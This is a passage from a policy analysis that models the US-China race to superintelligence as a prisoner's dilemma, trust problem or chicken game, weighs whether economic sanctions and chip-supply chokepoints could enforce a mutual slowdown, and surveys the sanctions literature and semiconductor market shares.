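| **Washington races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

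Washington now prefers to pause if Beijing pauses and to race if Beijing races. If both pause or both race, neither side gains by changing its choice alone, so both outcomes are stable. Both sides much prefer pausing together, but each will pause only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. With these payoffs, pausing is the better choice for Washington as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that Beijing will pause.

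In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| | Beijing pauses | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Washington races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of chicken, each side wants to race if the other backs down, and to back down if the other races. The stable outcomes are the two in which one side backs down, so each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) matches chicken with brinkmanship, the prisoner's dilemma with races for capability, and the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices.

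*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), treats chicken as unrealistic for AI. In its model, chicken could arise only if the more cautious country were also the more likely to win. But the model assumes that one racing country is as dangerous as two. If two racing countries were much more likely to end up at war, giving way could be less bad than racing too, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Chicken therefore deserves some weight, but less than the other two games.

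### What decides between them

Abraham and colleagues reduce the choice between the prisoner's dilemma and the trust problem to one inequality. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first and B the value of coming second. Let c be the expected harm to both countries if either of them accelerates, and x the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

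(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a trust problem if c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a more detailed model, which also covers unequal rivals. It has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
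- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- Uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh the gap.

Each state either pauses, which means taking full precautions, or races with a safety level of 0.85. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. Roussel and colleagues base this rough figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control.

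Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, and the chance of winning follows Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, with 1/σ in place of their m. A state with safety level s, facing a rival with safety level r, then expects

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Roussel and colleagues' important change from Armstrong and colleagues' model is C, which lets a government consider disaster far worse than defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government at the highest level of hostility considers the two equally bad, which corresponds to a C of zero.

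### A worked example

The following example is an illustration that uses these formulas, not a calculation from the paper. The two states are equal and the winner takes all, so a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer wins 90 percent of the time. Each state's expected payoffs are:

| What happens | Payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 5 | If C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
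| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races alone | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.63 | 0.09 | −3.29 |
| This state pauses alone | 0.1 − 0.135C | −0.04 | −0.58 | −3.95 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.33 | −4.08 |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by racing when 0.765 − 0.135C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below about 2. If its rival races, it does better by racing until C reaches about 22. When C is below 2, each state therefore races whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 2 and 22, each does better by matching the other's choice, so they have a trust problem. When C is above 22, each pauses even if the other races.

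The second threshold is so high because pausing alone achieves very little. The rival keeps racing and wins nine times in ten, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 13.5 percent, while the pausing state's chance of a safe win falls from 42.5 to 10 percent. Very few governments would accept that exchange, which is why a country can sincerely fear superintelligence and still refuse to pause first.

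The first threshold is low by comparison. A C of 2 means that the loss from a safe defeat to catastrophe is twice as large as the gain from a safe defeat to victory. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, a government that accepts the 15 percent figure would have to hate defeat intensely to put C below 2.

The example can also become a game of chicken if two racers create a danger that one racer does not. At C = 1, this happens, for example, if racing against each other brings a risk of war that lowers each state's expected payoff by more than about 0.31. Each state would then race if its rival paused, but pause if its rival raced.

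### What moves a pair of states

Roussel and colleagues find a fourth outcome when the states are unequal, in which the leader pauses and only the laggard races. The next table extends the illustration to unequal states. As before, racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by nine.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Only the laggard races | Trust problem | Both pause |
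|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal states) | C below 2.0 | Never | 2.0 to 21.7 | Above 21.7 |
| 80% | C below 3.7 | Never | 3.7 to 8.1 | Above 8.1 |
| 95% | C below 1.3 | 1.3 to 4.6 | Never | Above 4.6 |

A comfortable leader has little to gain from racing, so it can pause even if the laggard doesn't. The laggard has more to gain. In the last row, it has a 5 percent chance of winning if both sides pause and a 32 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. In this model, then, avoiding catastrophe is nearly all Beijing would gain from a slowdown that preserves the American lead. The wider the gap, the more the laggard must fear catastrophe before it will pause. The model's gap doesn't convert into months, so nobody can say which row describes the United States and China.

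A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier for both countries. Halving W in the equal case lowers the two thresholds from about 2 and 22 to about 0.5 and 10, because the loser has less to fear. Greater uncertainty also helps, because a government has less reason to race if racing often fails. Roussel and colleagues plot their results for σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. Between equal states, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers a lone racer's chance of winning from 82 to 68 percent and the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

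An important and generous assumption in the model is that a pause is a slower but perfectly safe route to superintelligence, and that one of the two states still wins at the end. A moratorium with no end date would be worth less to a state that expected to win, and a pause that left some danger would be worth less to both.

It also lets each state choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two competitors change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster starts when the more capable competitor gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it grows as the gap widens. They find three similar ranges. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. They wrote the model for companies, which lose only their profits in a disaster, but they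 think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Pacing in their model is awkward for Washington, however, because the leader can lose its lead. It advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety research and then waits, while the follower keeps racing until it draws level. Hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain, since one competitor can gain an advantage before the other can respond. Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict this, finding that knowing a rival's ability can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and so can't respond to a rival's moves.

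Abraham and colleagues also studied repeated choices, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. If AGI is unlikely to come soon, what countries earn from ordinary AI in the meantime matters more. Caution can then last if it earns them more over the years than mutual racing, because a country that starts racing loses those earnings when the other follows. As AGI gets closer, the prize for coming first matters more, so restraint may be hardest to sustain in the period when it is most important.

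### The case for a trust problem

Supporters of a race believe that winning it would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave engineers the least time to adapt their methods for controlling AI. So anyone who expects a decisive advantage should also expect a high risk of losing control of the AI.

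They apply similar reasoning to war. An American project could avoid a serious risk of conflict in three cases: China does not understand what superintelligence would mean, China cannot tell how close the Americans are, or China expects to win. In the first case, there is no rival to race against. The second is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres. In the third, the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

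Their last danger is that a system able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower courts, parliaments and elections at home, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. This gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it is weaker evidence that governments will avoid one. A leader who expects to control the system may not see the extra power as a drawback, and the Chinese Communist Party has no democratic checks to protect.

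Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust problem by changing the payoffs in three steps. First they cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. They list five catastrophic risks, and solving the alignment problem would remove only one. The other four are misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. After this step, both sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by racing.

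Next they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for a mutual pause, because theft or sabotage by a rival might keep the winner's lead from becoming decisive. Finally, they raise the payoff for a mutual pause from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation, which might include joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

The final step is the weakest, because it assumes the pause would bring benefits that the two governments would still have to negotiate. But the first step is probably too cautious. It counts the danger of catastrophe only when both states race, though a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. Subtracting that danger from the payoff for racing alone could have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust problem, even without counting any benefits from cooperation.

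*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a simpler version of the argument. Suppose that catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, measured from a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and that a state racing alone is sure to win. A mutual pause is then stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds

1 / (1 + k)

A 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to justify restraint if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is replying to Hunter Ash, who wrote that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That threshold would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

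Ash's main fear is of a rival who builds superintelligence in secret and wins. The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because that doesn't affect whether a state would race against a rival it knew had paused. The fear of losing therefore doesn't turn a trust problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make trust very hard to get by raising how confident a state must be that its rival will pause. With a 15 percent risk and k = 9, a state should pause if it is more than 63 percent confident, assuming that defeat is as bad as victory is good. If defeat is five times as bad, it needs to be 84 percent confident.

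### Why leaders might race anyway

All these arguments assume that leaders see a serious risk of catastrophe, and many may not. In the worked example, a government that put the risk at 5 percent instead of 15 would race against a pausing rival unless C was above about 8. At 1 percent, the threshold is about 43. Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, but company heads do not decide whether a country signs a treaty. Xi Jinping has mentioned the loss of control in a speech, which shows he is aware of the danger, but not how large he thinks it is.

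Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. But most of that evidence is about researchers, the public and officials whose job is safety. The Qiushi essay is better evidence about Beijing.

The two governments may also disagree about the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides assess these the same way, and they note that different perceptions would change each side's choices. Suppose, in the worked example, that both governments set C at 10, but Washington puts the risk at 1 percent and Beijing puts it at 15 percent. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would join a mutual pause but won't pause alone, so it races too. One unworried government is enough to start a race, and a worried one may also race if it merely suspects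 that the other is unworried.

Even leaders who agree that the risk is serious may prefer to take it themselves. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build. The argument is weakest at the 20 percent estimate, which is a judgement about China's behaviour. If an agreement brought it below 10 percent, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

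A country that expects to win may also prefer racing to a pause. In the essay's model, a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so the favourite gives up a probable victory. If k is 9 and one side expects to win 80 percent of the time, it prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause whenever the risk is below about 6 percent. Game theorists call this deadlock, and trust does not resolve it because the favourite does not want the pause. Roussel and colleagues get a more hopeful result for the leader because the pause in their model preserves its lead. The terms of a slowdown therefore matter as much as the fear of catastrophe. A slowdown that freezes the positions suits the leader and gives the laggard little, while the leader has most to lose from one that lets the laggard catch up or rules out superintelligence for good.

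A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that an ageing leader might place a high value on winning quickly, because superintelligence could seem like the only chance of living much longer. The author replied that government leaders are not yet thinking about life extension, and the reader answered that they will start when they take extinction seriously.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The only addition that could create conditions for cooperation is a growing risk of catastrophe for everyone. Katzke and Futerman start from a very different position, but in both analyses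 the shared danger makes restraint rational.

The claim that the two countries are locked into racing is unproven. It holds for governments that think the risk is small, or that care about victory nearly as much as survival. For governments that believe the risk of human extinction is about 15 percent, the trust problem is the better description. Which description fits Washington and Beijing today depends mainly on what a few leaders believe, and the evidence about those beliefs is poor.

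### What an outside lever would have to change

In a prisoner's dilemma, outside pressure has to make racing alone worth less than a mutual pause. At C = 1 in the worked example, that means cutting the lone racer's payoff by at least 0.13, or 13 percent of the value of a safe win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point for such enforcement. The alternative is to change how leaders see the risk. Unlike a tariff, evidence of AI slipping out of control can do that.

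In a trust problem, each government prefers a mutual pause but isn't confident that the other will pause. How much confidence it needs depends on C. In the worked example with equal states, when C is 3, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 67 percent likely to do the same. The figure falls to 38 percent when C is 5 and 14 percent when C is 10. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that verification can be far from perfect, but only if both governments think catastrophe is much worse than defeat. If C is just above the threshold for a trust problem, each government would need to be nearly certain that the other will pause. A government also needs less confidence if being cheated would do it less damage.

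The laggard needs another reason to pause, because a pause that freezes its position offers it little besides safety. Guaranteed access to the benefits of advanced AI, or credible limits on how the winner could use its power, would reduce W and make losing easier to accept. Pressure that widens the gap makes the leader more willing to pause but, over much of the range, makes the laggard less willing.

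Any such measure also has to change both countries' incentives. If the United States threatens China with economic harm, it makes racing less attractive to China but does not reduce the American incentive to race. China would then have good reason to expect the United States to race, and would pause only if it feared catastrophe very strongly or if the threatened harm outweighed the danger of losing.

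## What economic leverage is and when it works

A country has economic leverage over another when it controls something the other needs, such as a product, a market or a payment system, and can use that control to influence what the other does. Governments use this control in three ways. Denial means withholding goods or technology to weaken a rival, whatever the rival does. A conditional threat is a threat to harm the target only if it refuses a demand. An inducement is a reward for agreeing.

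Denial gives the target no reason to change its behaviour. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, therefore distinguishes it from economic sanctions, which aim to change a government's political choices. He describes an embargo on militarily useful goods as "not contingent, and therefore not coercive". Daniel Drezner gives an example of each in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024). During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted the technology the Soviet Union could buy, through an arrangement called CoCom, and made no real demand in return. In 1991, the United States put economic pressure on Israel with one clear demand, that it attend a peace conference in Madrid, and Israel's government gave in.

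A measure can be intended for both purposes but achieve only one. Pape's example is the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War, which weakened the German army but never produced the popular pressure that was supposed to make the government surrender.

Denial also limits threats, because a government that has already stopped selling a machine can no longer threaten to stop. It can offer to resume sales as an inducement, but the rival may doubt that a government trying to weaken it would follow through. The offer also loses value as the rival learns to manage without the machine. According to Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, there is little expectation that Washington will lift its controls on advanced chip-making technology, whatever Beijing does. If Beijing expects the same, those controls give it no reason to make concessions and a strong reason to develop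 its own technology. A government can preserve the threat by continuing to sell, but the rival then gets to use the goods in the meantime.

Threats and inducements cost the government using them (the "sender" in the research literature) money at different times. A successful threat costs little because the sender never has to carry it out, but if the threat fails, the sender must choose between an expensive trade war and a loss of credibility. The sender pays for an inducement when the target agrees.

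### Deterring and compelling

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to keep someone from starting something, from compellence, which tries to make them act or stop what they are already doing. Deterrence is usually easier because the side making the threat can wait, and a target that holds back can say it never meant to act. Compellence needs a deadline, and the target has to back down visibly.

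Pressing a country to slow down an AI programme it is already running is compellence. Threatening to punish whichever country resumes after both have paused is deterrence. Economic pressure should therefore be better at maintaining an agreement than at securing one, provided the country applying the pressure can detect a breach.

A commentary from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, lists explanations for why powerful states so often fail to coerce weaker ones. Todd Sechser argues that a powerful state cannot credibly promise not to make more demands later, so the target resists the current demand to discourage future ones. Another explanation is that powerful states demand too much.

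### Where leverage comes from

A country can gain leverage from a large market that others want to sell to, or from being the only supplier of something another country needs. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) adds a third source, which is control over the hubs of networks that everybody uses. Its main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each new member made the system more useful to the others, which made it harder for any bank to leave.

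A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. More generally, a chokepoint is a point in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that cutting off access does serious harm. Watching also matters for AI, because nobody can punish a secret breach without first detecting it.

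A state can use a hub on its territory as leverage only if it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could make internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut another country off. If hubs are spread over several countries, those countries have to act together. A commodity with many sellers and no shared infrastructure gives nobody this kind of power.

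Whether leverage works also depends on whom the sender threatens. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), a paper by three economists, compares pressure on companies with pressure on governments. A small threat can be enough to coerce a company, because an action that does the company little harm may be very valuable to the sender. The sender loses some of that advantage when it coerces a government instead, but the government may be able to influence companies that the sender cannot reach. For an AI slowdown, this favours pressure on governments, because other Chinese developers could overtake one that slowed down under a foreign threat.

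### What makes pressure work

Economic pressure often does harm more easily than it changes policy. Western sanctions left the Iranian and Russian economies performing well below their potential, but an essay in Cato Unbound, written after Russia annexed Crimea, concluded that "Substantial economic pain does not reliably deliver political acquiescence". Pressure is more likely to change a policy under five conditions, three of which come from the political scientist William Norris. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay in China Focus, applies his framework to US-China trade. Iacoviello stresses the need for credible commitments.

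1. The target depends on the exchange more than the sender does.
2. The target has no ready substitute.
3. The target can afford to grant the demand.
4. The target believes that the sender will carry out the threat.
5. The target believes that the harm will stop if it complies.

The League of Nations failed on several of these counts when it imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935. It left out oil, the import that mattered most, partly because its members feared for their own economies. The League phased in the sanctions, which gave Italy time to adapt. The Italian government built up domestic industries and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings. The League's members lost their resolve before Italy did and abandoned the sanctions.

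Substitutes weaken economic leverage in large, flexible economies. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, according to China Focus, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Chinese manufacturers had themselves moved production to Vietnam. Financial sanctions can prevent more of these workarounds. The United States and the European Union hurt Iran's oil trade by blocking payments to its central bank, without having to stop every tanker.

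For AI, the size of the demand may matter most. No amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it regards as existential, and RUSI calls American aims towards Chinese technology "maximalist, and therefore unattainable" because they include capping China's future growth. China would have to accept probable defeat to pause while the United States races, but it would give up much less if both paused.

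China Focus concludes that a decade of American tariffs and export controls (rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them) met none of Norris's three conditions. That explains why they won few concessions. The export controls may still have worked, because a measure meant to deny technology can slow a rival without persuading it to make concessions.

### How often sanctions have worked

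Estimates of how often economic pressure succeeds range from 4 to 56 percent, depending mainly on what the researchers count. The best-known study, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, covered 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Forty cases, about a third, succeeded. The rate was 33 percent for modest policy changes and 25 percent for most major ones. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007), covered 174 cases, and the overall rate was still about a third.

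Pape re-examined the 40 successes. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after the sanctions or the threat of them, and had no more credible reason for conceding.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| Trade dispute, not a political demand | 6 |
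| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

Some of the corrections are hard to dispute. Greece backed down in 1925 after the League's council had rejected sanctions and chosen a show of naval force instead. Rhodesia's white government withstood sanctions for over a decade and gave in when guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. Elliott and Pape argued about the recount in the same journal, and Pape held to his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

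Pape found five successes in 115 cases of sanctions, a rate of 4 percent. He studied whether sanctions achieve political goals by themselves, not whether they make force more effective. His figure is a reason not to rely on trade pressure alone, though it is a poor estimate of how much that pressure adds when combined with other kinds.

A study that covers only imposed sanctions may also miss the easiest successes. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede once it believes the threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful coercion should therefore end before sanctions begin, and that the sanctions governments do impose should mostly involve stubborn targets.

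*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers 1,412 cases that allow a partial test. The sender only threatened sanctions in 567 of them and imposed sanctions in the other 845. The success rate is 27 percent of all cases if success means that the target gave in at least partly. It rises to 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count and cases with unknown outcomes are excluded. Of the 576 successes on that broader definition, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began.

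Drezner is right that a large share of successes happen before sanctions start, but the counts do not show that most do, or that a threat is more likely to work than a sanction. Cases that stopped at a threat succeeded 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for imposed sanctions. However, the 46 percent leaves out many failed threats, because a case counts as imposed if the threat failed and the sender followed through. If every imposed case had begun with a threat, threats would have worked only 19 percent of the time.

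Few of these cases resemble a demand that a great power slow down a technology it considers decisive. Nearly half are trade disputes. Another 71 are American threats meant to make members of the International Criminal Court exempt Americans from prosecution. On the strict definition, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for sanctions by one country, which suggests that cooperation helps. The data are much less informative about inducements, because the researchers looked for them only where a sender had imposed sanctions.

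### Why rivals concede least

Mild economic pressure on a friendly country can work when harsher pressure on an adversary fails. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, but it stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out. Soon afterwards, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building. The dispute helped bring down the Israeli government, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements.

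*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) argues that adversaries often sanction each other but rarely win concessions, while allies seldom sanction each other but can win a lot when they do. A country that expects more disputes with the country sanctioning it worries that conceding will weaken its position and make it look easy to push around. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it gives more weight to the immediate harm. Drezner's theory allows for moderate concessions from an adversary if sanctions would hurt it far more than the country imposing them, but predicts minor ones if the two would suffer about equally.

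This makes it harder to pressure Beijing or Washington, since each expects many more conflicts with the other. A mutual slowdown may be a partial exception, because if both sides slow down equally and can check that the other has, complying gives the sender less of an advantage in the next dispute. But the target would still have shown that threats work on it, and a pause that froze an American lead would look to Beijing much like an ordinary concession.

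### How coercion wears out leverage

Threats also prompt the target, and everyone watching, to depend less on the sender. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications, and Germany responded to British control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this response. Other countries first decide how far to rely on a dominant power and how much to support their own alternatives. The dominant power then makes demands and threatens to cut off any country that refuses. The most it can demand is the difference between what a country gains by dealing with it and what that country could gain alone.

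Suppose, for example, that using the dominant power's payment system is worth 10 to a country. A well-developed system of its own would be worth 6, but a neglected one only 4. If the country relies on the foreign system and neglects its own, the dominant power can demand 6 and leave it with 4. A country that expects this demand develops its own system instead and gets 6. The dominant power then gets nothing, so the two together have 6 instead of the 10 they could have shared.

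In the simplest version of the model, every country reacts this way and the dominant power loses all its leverage. It would do better if it could commit in advance to taking only 2, because the country would then join and keep 8. Clayton and colleagues see international organisations partly as a way for a powerful country to make such commitments. On this view, a powerful country that makes frequent threats uses up its leverage.

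Leverage also falls sharply when a target finds even a small alternative. Clayton and colleagues contrast control of 95 percent of an input with control of 85 percent. To see why the difference is large, suppose that different suppliers' versions of an input are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 3). If the sender supplies a share h of what the target spends on the input, a cut-off multiplies the input's effective cost by

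1 / √(1 − h)

When one rival supplies 95 percent of an input, the cost rises to about 4.5 times its original level, compared with about 2.6 times at 85 percent. Getting that tenth of the supply from a new source therefore removes more than half of the extra cost, but going from 55 to 45 percent makes little difference. A government that wants protection can concentrate on the few inputs it gets almost entirely from one rival and leave most of its trade alone.

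The model simplifies the US-China case in two ways that make coercion look easier than it is. In the model, only one country can make threats, so nobody retaliates. The dominant power also threatens each company separately, and cutting off one tiny company costs it nothing. Cutting off all of China or all of the United States would cost the sender a great deal, and the target would consider that when deciding whether to believe the threat.

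### How large a penalty would have to be

The earlier example of two equal states gives a rough idea of how much harm a sender would have to threaten. When C, the damage from losing control of AI, is 1, a state gets 0.63 of the value of a safe win by racing alone and 0.50 if both pause. So if the sender pauses, the target does better by pausing too when the expected penalty for racing is above 0.13.

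If the sender keeps racing, the target gets about 0.28 by racing too and −0.04 by pausing. The penalty must then exceed 0.31, because it must also make up for the danger of being left behind. In general, for the target to pause, it must expect a penalty of more than 0.265 − 0.135C if the sender pauses, or 0.325 − 0.015C if the sender races.

| How bad losing control would be (C) | Penalty needed if the sender pauses | Penalty needed if the sender races |
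|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 2 | None | 0.30 |
| 5 | None | 0.25 |
| 10 | None | 0.18 |

A sender that pauses needs a much smaller threat, and it needs none once C reaches about 2, as long as the target trusts it to keep pausing. Fear of catastrophe reduces the required threat far less if the sender keeps racing. If the target thinks the sender is equally likely to pause or race, the penalty at C = 1 must exceed 0.22.

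These figures are expected penalties, so the threatened harm has to be larger. Let L be the harm, p the chance that the target suffers it if it races, and q the chance that it suffers it even if it pauses. What influences the target's choice is

(p − q) × L

Suppose the sender has an 80 percent chance of noticing that the target is racing, and a 60 percent chance of carrying out its threat if it notices. Then p is 0.48. If the target is sure that pausing will spare it, q is zero, and the harm has to exceed 0.27 if the sender pauses and 0.65 if the sender races. If the target sees a 20 percent chance of punishment even when it pauses, these figures rise to 0.46 and 1.11. At 1.11, the sender would have to threaten something worse than the loss of a safe victory in the race. A promise to spare a target that pauses can therefore matter as much as the threat. A trusted reward for pausing also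 helps, because each 0.01 of reward lowers the required expected penalty by 0.01.

A threat to cut off AI inputs such as chips could also work by making a racer less likely to win. At C = 1, a lone racer's payoff is 0.7 times its chance of winning. If losing access to chips cut that chance from 90 percent to below 71 percent, racing would no longer be worth it, even without wider economic damage. The threat works only if the target still has access to the inputs.

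Nobody knows how to convert a fall in national income into the value of winning a race to superintelligence. If leaders think the winner will dominate the world, 0.13 of that prize may be more than any trade embargo could take away. If they see mainly a commercial prize, a much smaller threat might be enough. The example also leaves out retaliation, the sender's own losses and the target's fear of looking weak, all of which make coercion harder. And it holds L fixed, although the harm a sender can threaten shrinks as the target builds substitutes, possibly while superintelligence gets closer and the temptation to race grows.

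## Which side can cut off what

The United States and its allies control most of the steps in making an AI chip, while China controls the refining of several minerals that factories elsewhere need. A chip embargo slows AI development directly, but its full effect takes years. An embargo on Chinese magnets works faster and can stop a car factory within weeks, though it barely affects AI.

### From chip design to data centre

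Engineers design AI chips with specialised software, which they use to lay out tens of billions of transistors and check the circuit before anyone manufactures it. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence sell most of this software, along with Siemens EDA, a largely American business with a German owner. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, with AMD well behind. Neither has factories, so both send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan.

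TSMC builds each chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine coats the disc with a light-sensitive resin, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, and other machines etch material away or deposit more. The lithography machine largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest layers, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese chipmakers use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer lines. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, report that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, reached the 7-nanometre generation this way. SMIC has reportedly made 5-nanometre chips too, but expensively and with many defects.

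The finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the speed of this transfer typically determines how large a model can be and how many requests it can serve. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power.

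The market shares below are rounded figures for 2025. Nobody has measured the replacement times, so these are rough judgements.

| Step | Main suppliers | Harm to China from a full cutoff | Time for China to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, about three-quarters of sales | New advanced designs slow down | Several years for the most advanced chips |
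| AI chips | Nvidia, at least 80 percent of sales | Less new compute, though installed chips keep working | Weaker Chinese chips exist, but matching Nvidia in quality and volume would take years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90 percent of the most advanced chips | Designers must use SMIC, which makes fewer and worse chips | Probably not before China has its own EUV machines |
| Lithography | ASML, all EUV and nearly all advanced DUV machines | Advanced production could stop as machines fail | About 2030 or later for EUV |
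| Coating, etching and deposition | Tokyo Electron of Japan, about 90 percent of coating machines; American firms strong in the rest | Factories expand more slowly | Shortest for etching and deposition |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, nearly all | Fewer complete AI chips | A few years |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 60 percent | Rented compute disappears at once | As long as it takes to obtain chips |

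Esposito and Sergi call chipmaking equipment perhaps "the most genuine chokepoint" in the competition. China's lithography industry meets only about 1 percent of the country's needs, according to CSIS. By contrast, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* rates Chinese etching and deposition machines at or near the level that advanced chips require, although China would struggle to build enough of them quickly.

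Cutting off cloud services may suit a conditional threat better than any other step. A chip that China has already bought keeps working after an embargo, but a data centre can end a rental immediately and restore it just as fast. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

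### What China controls

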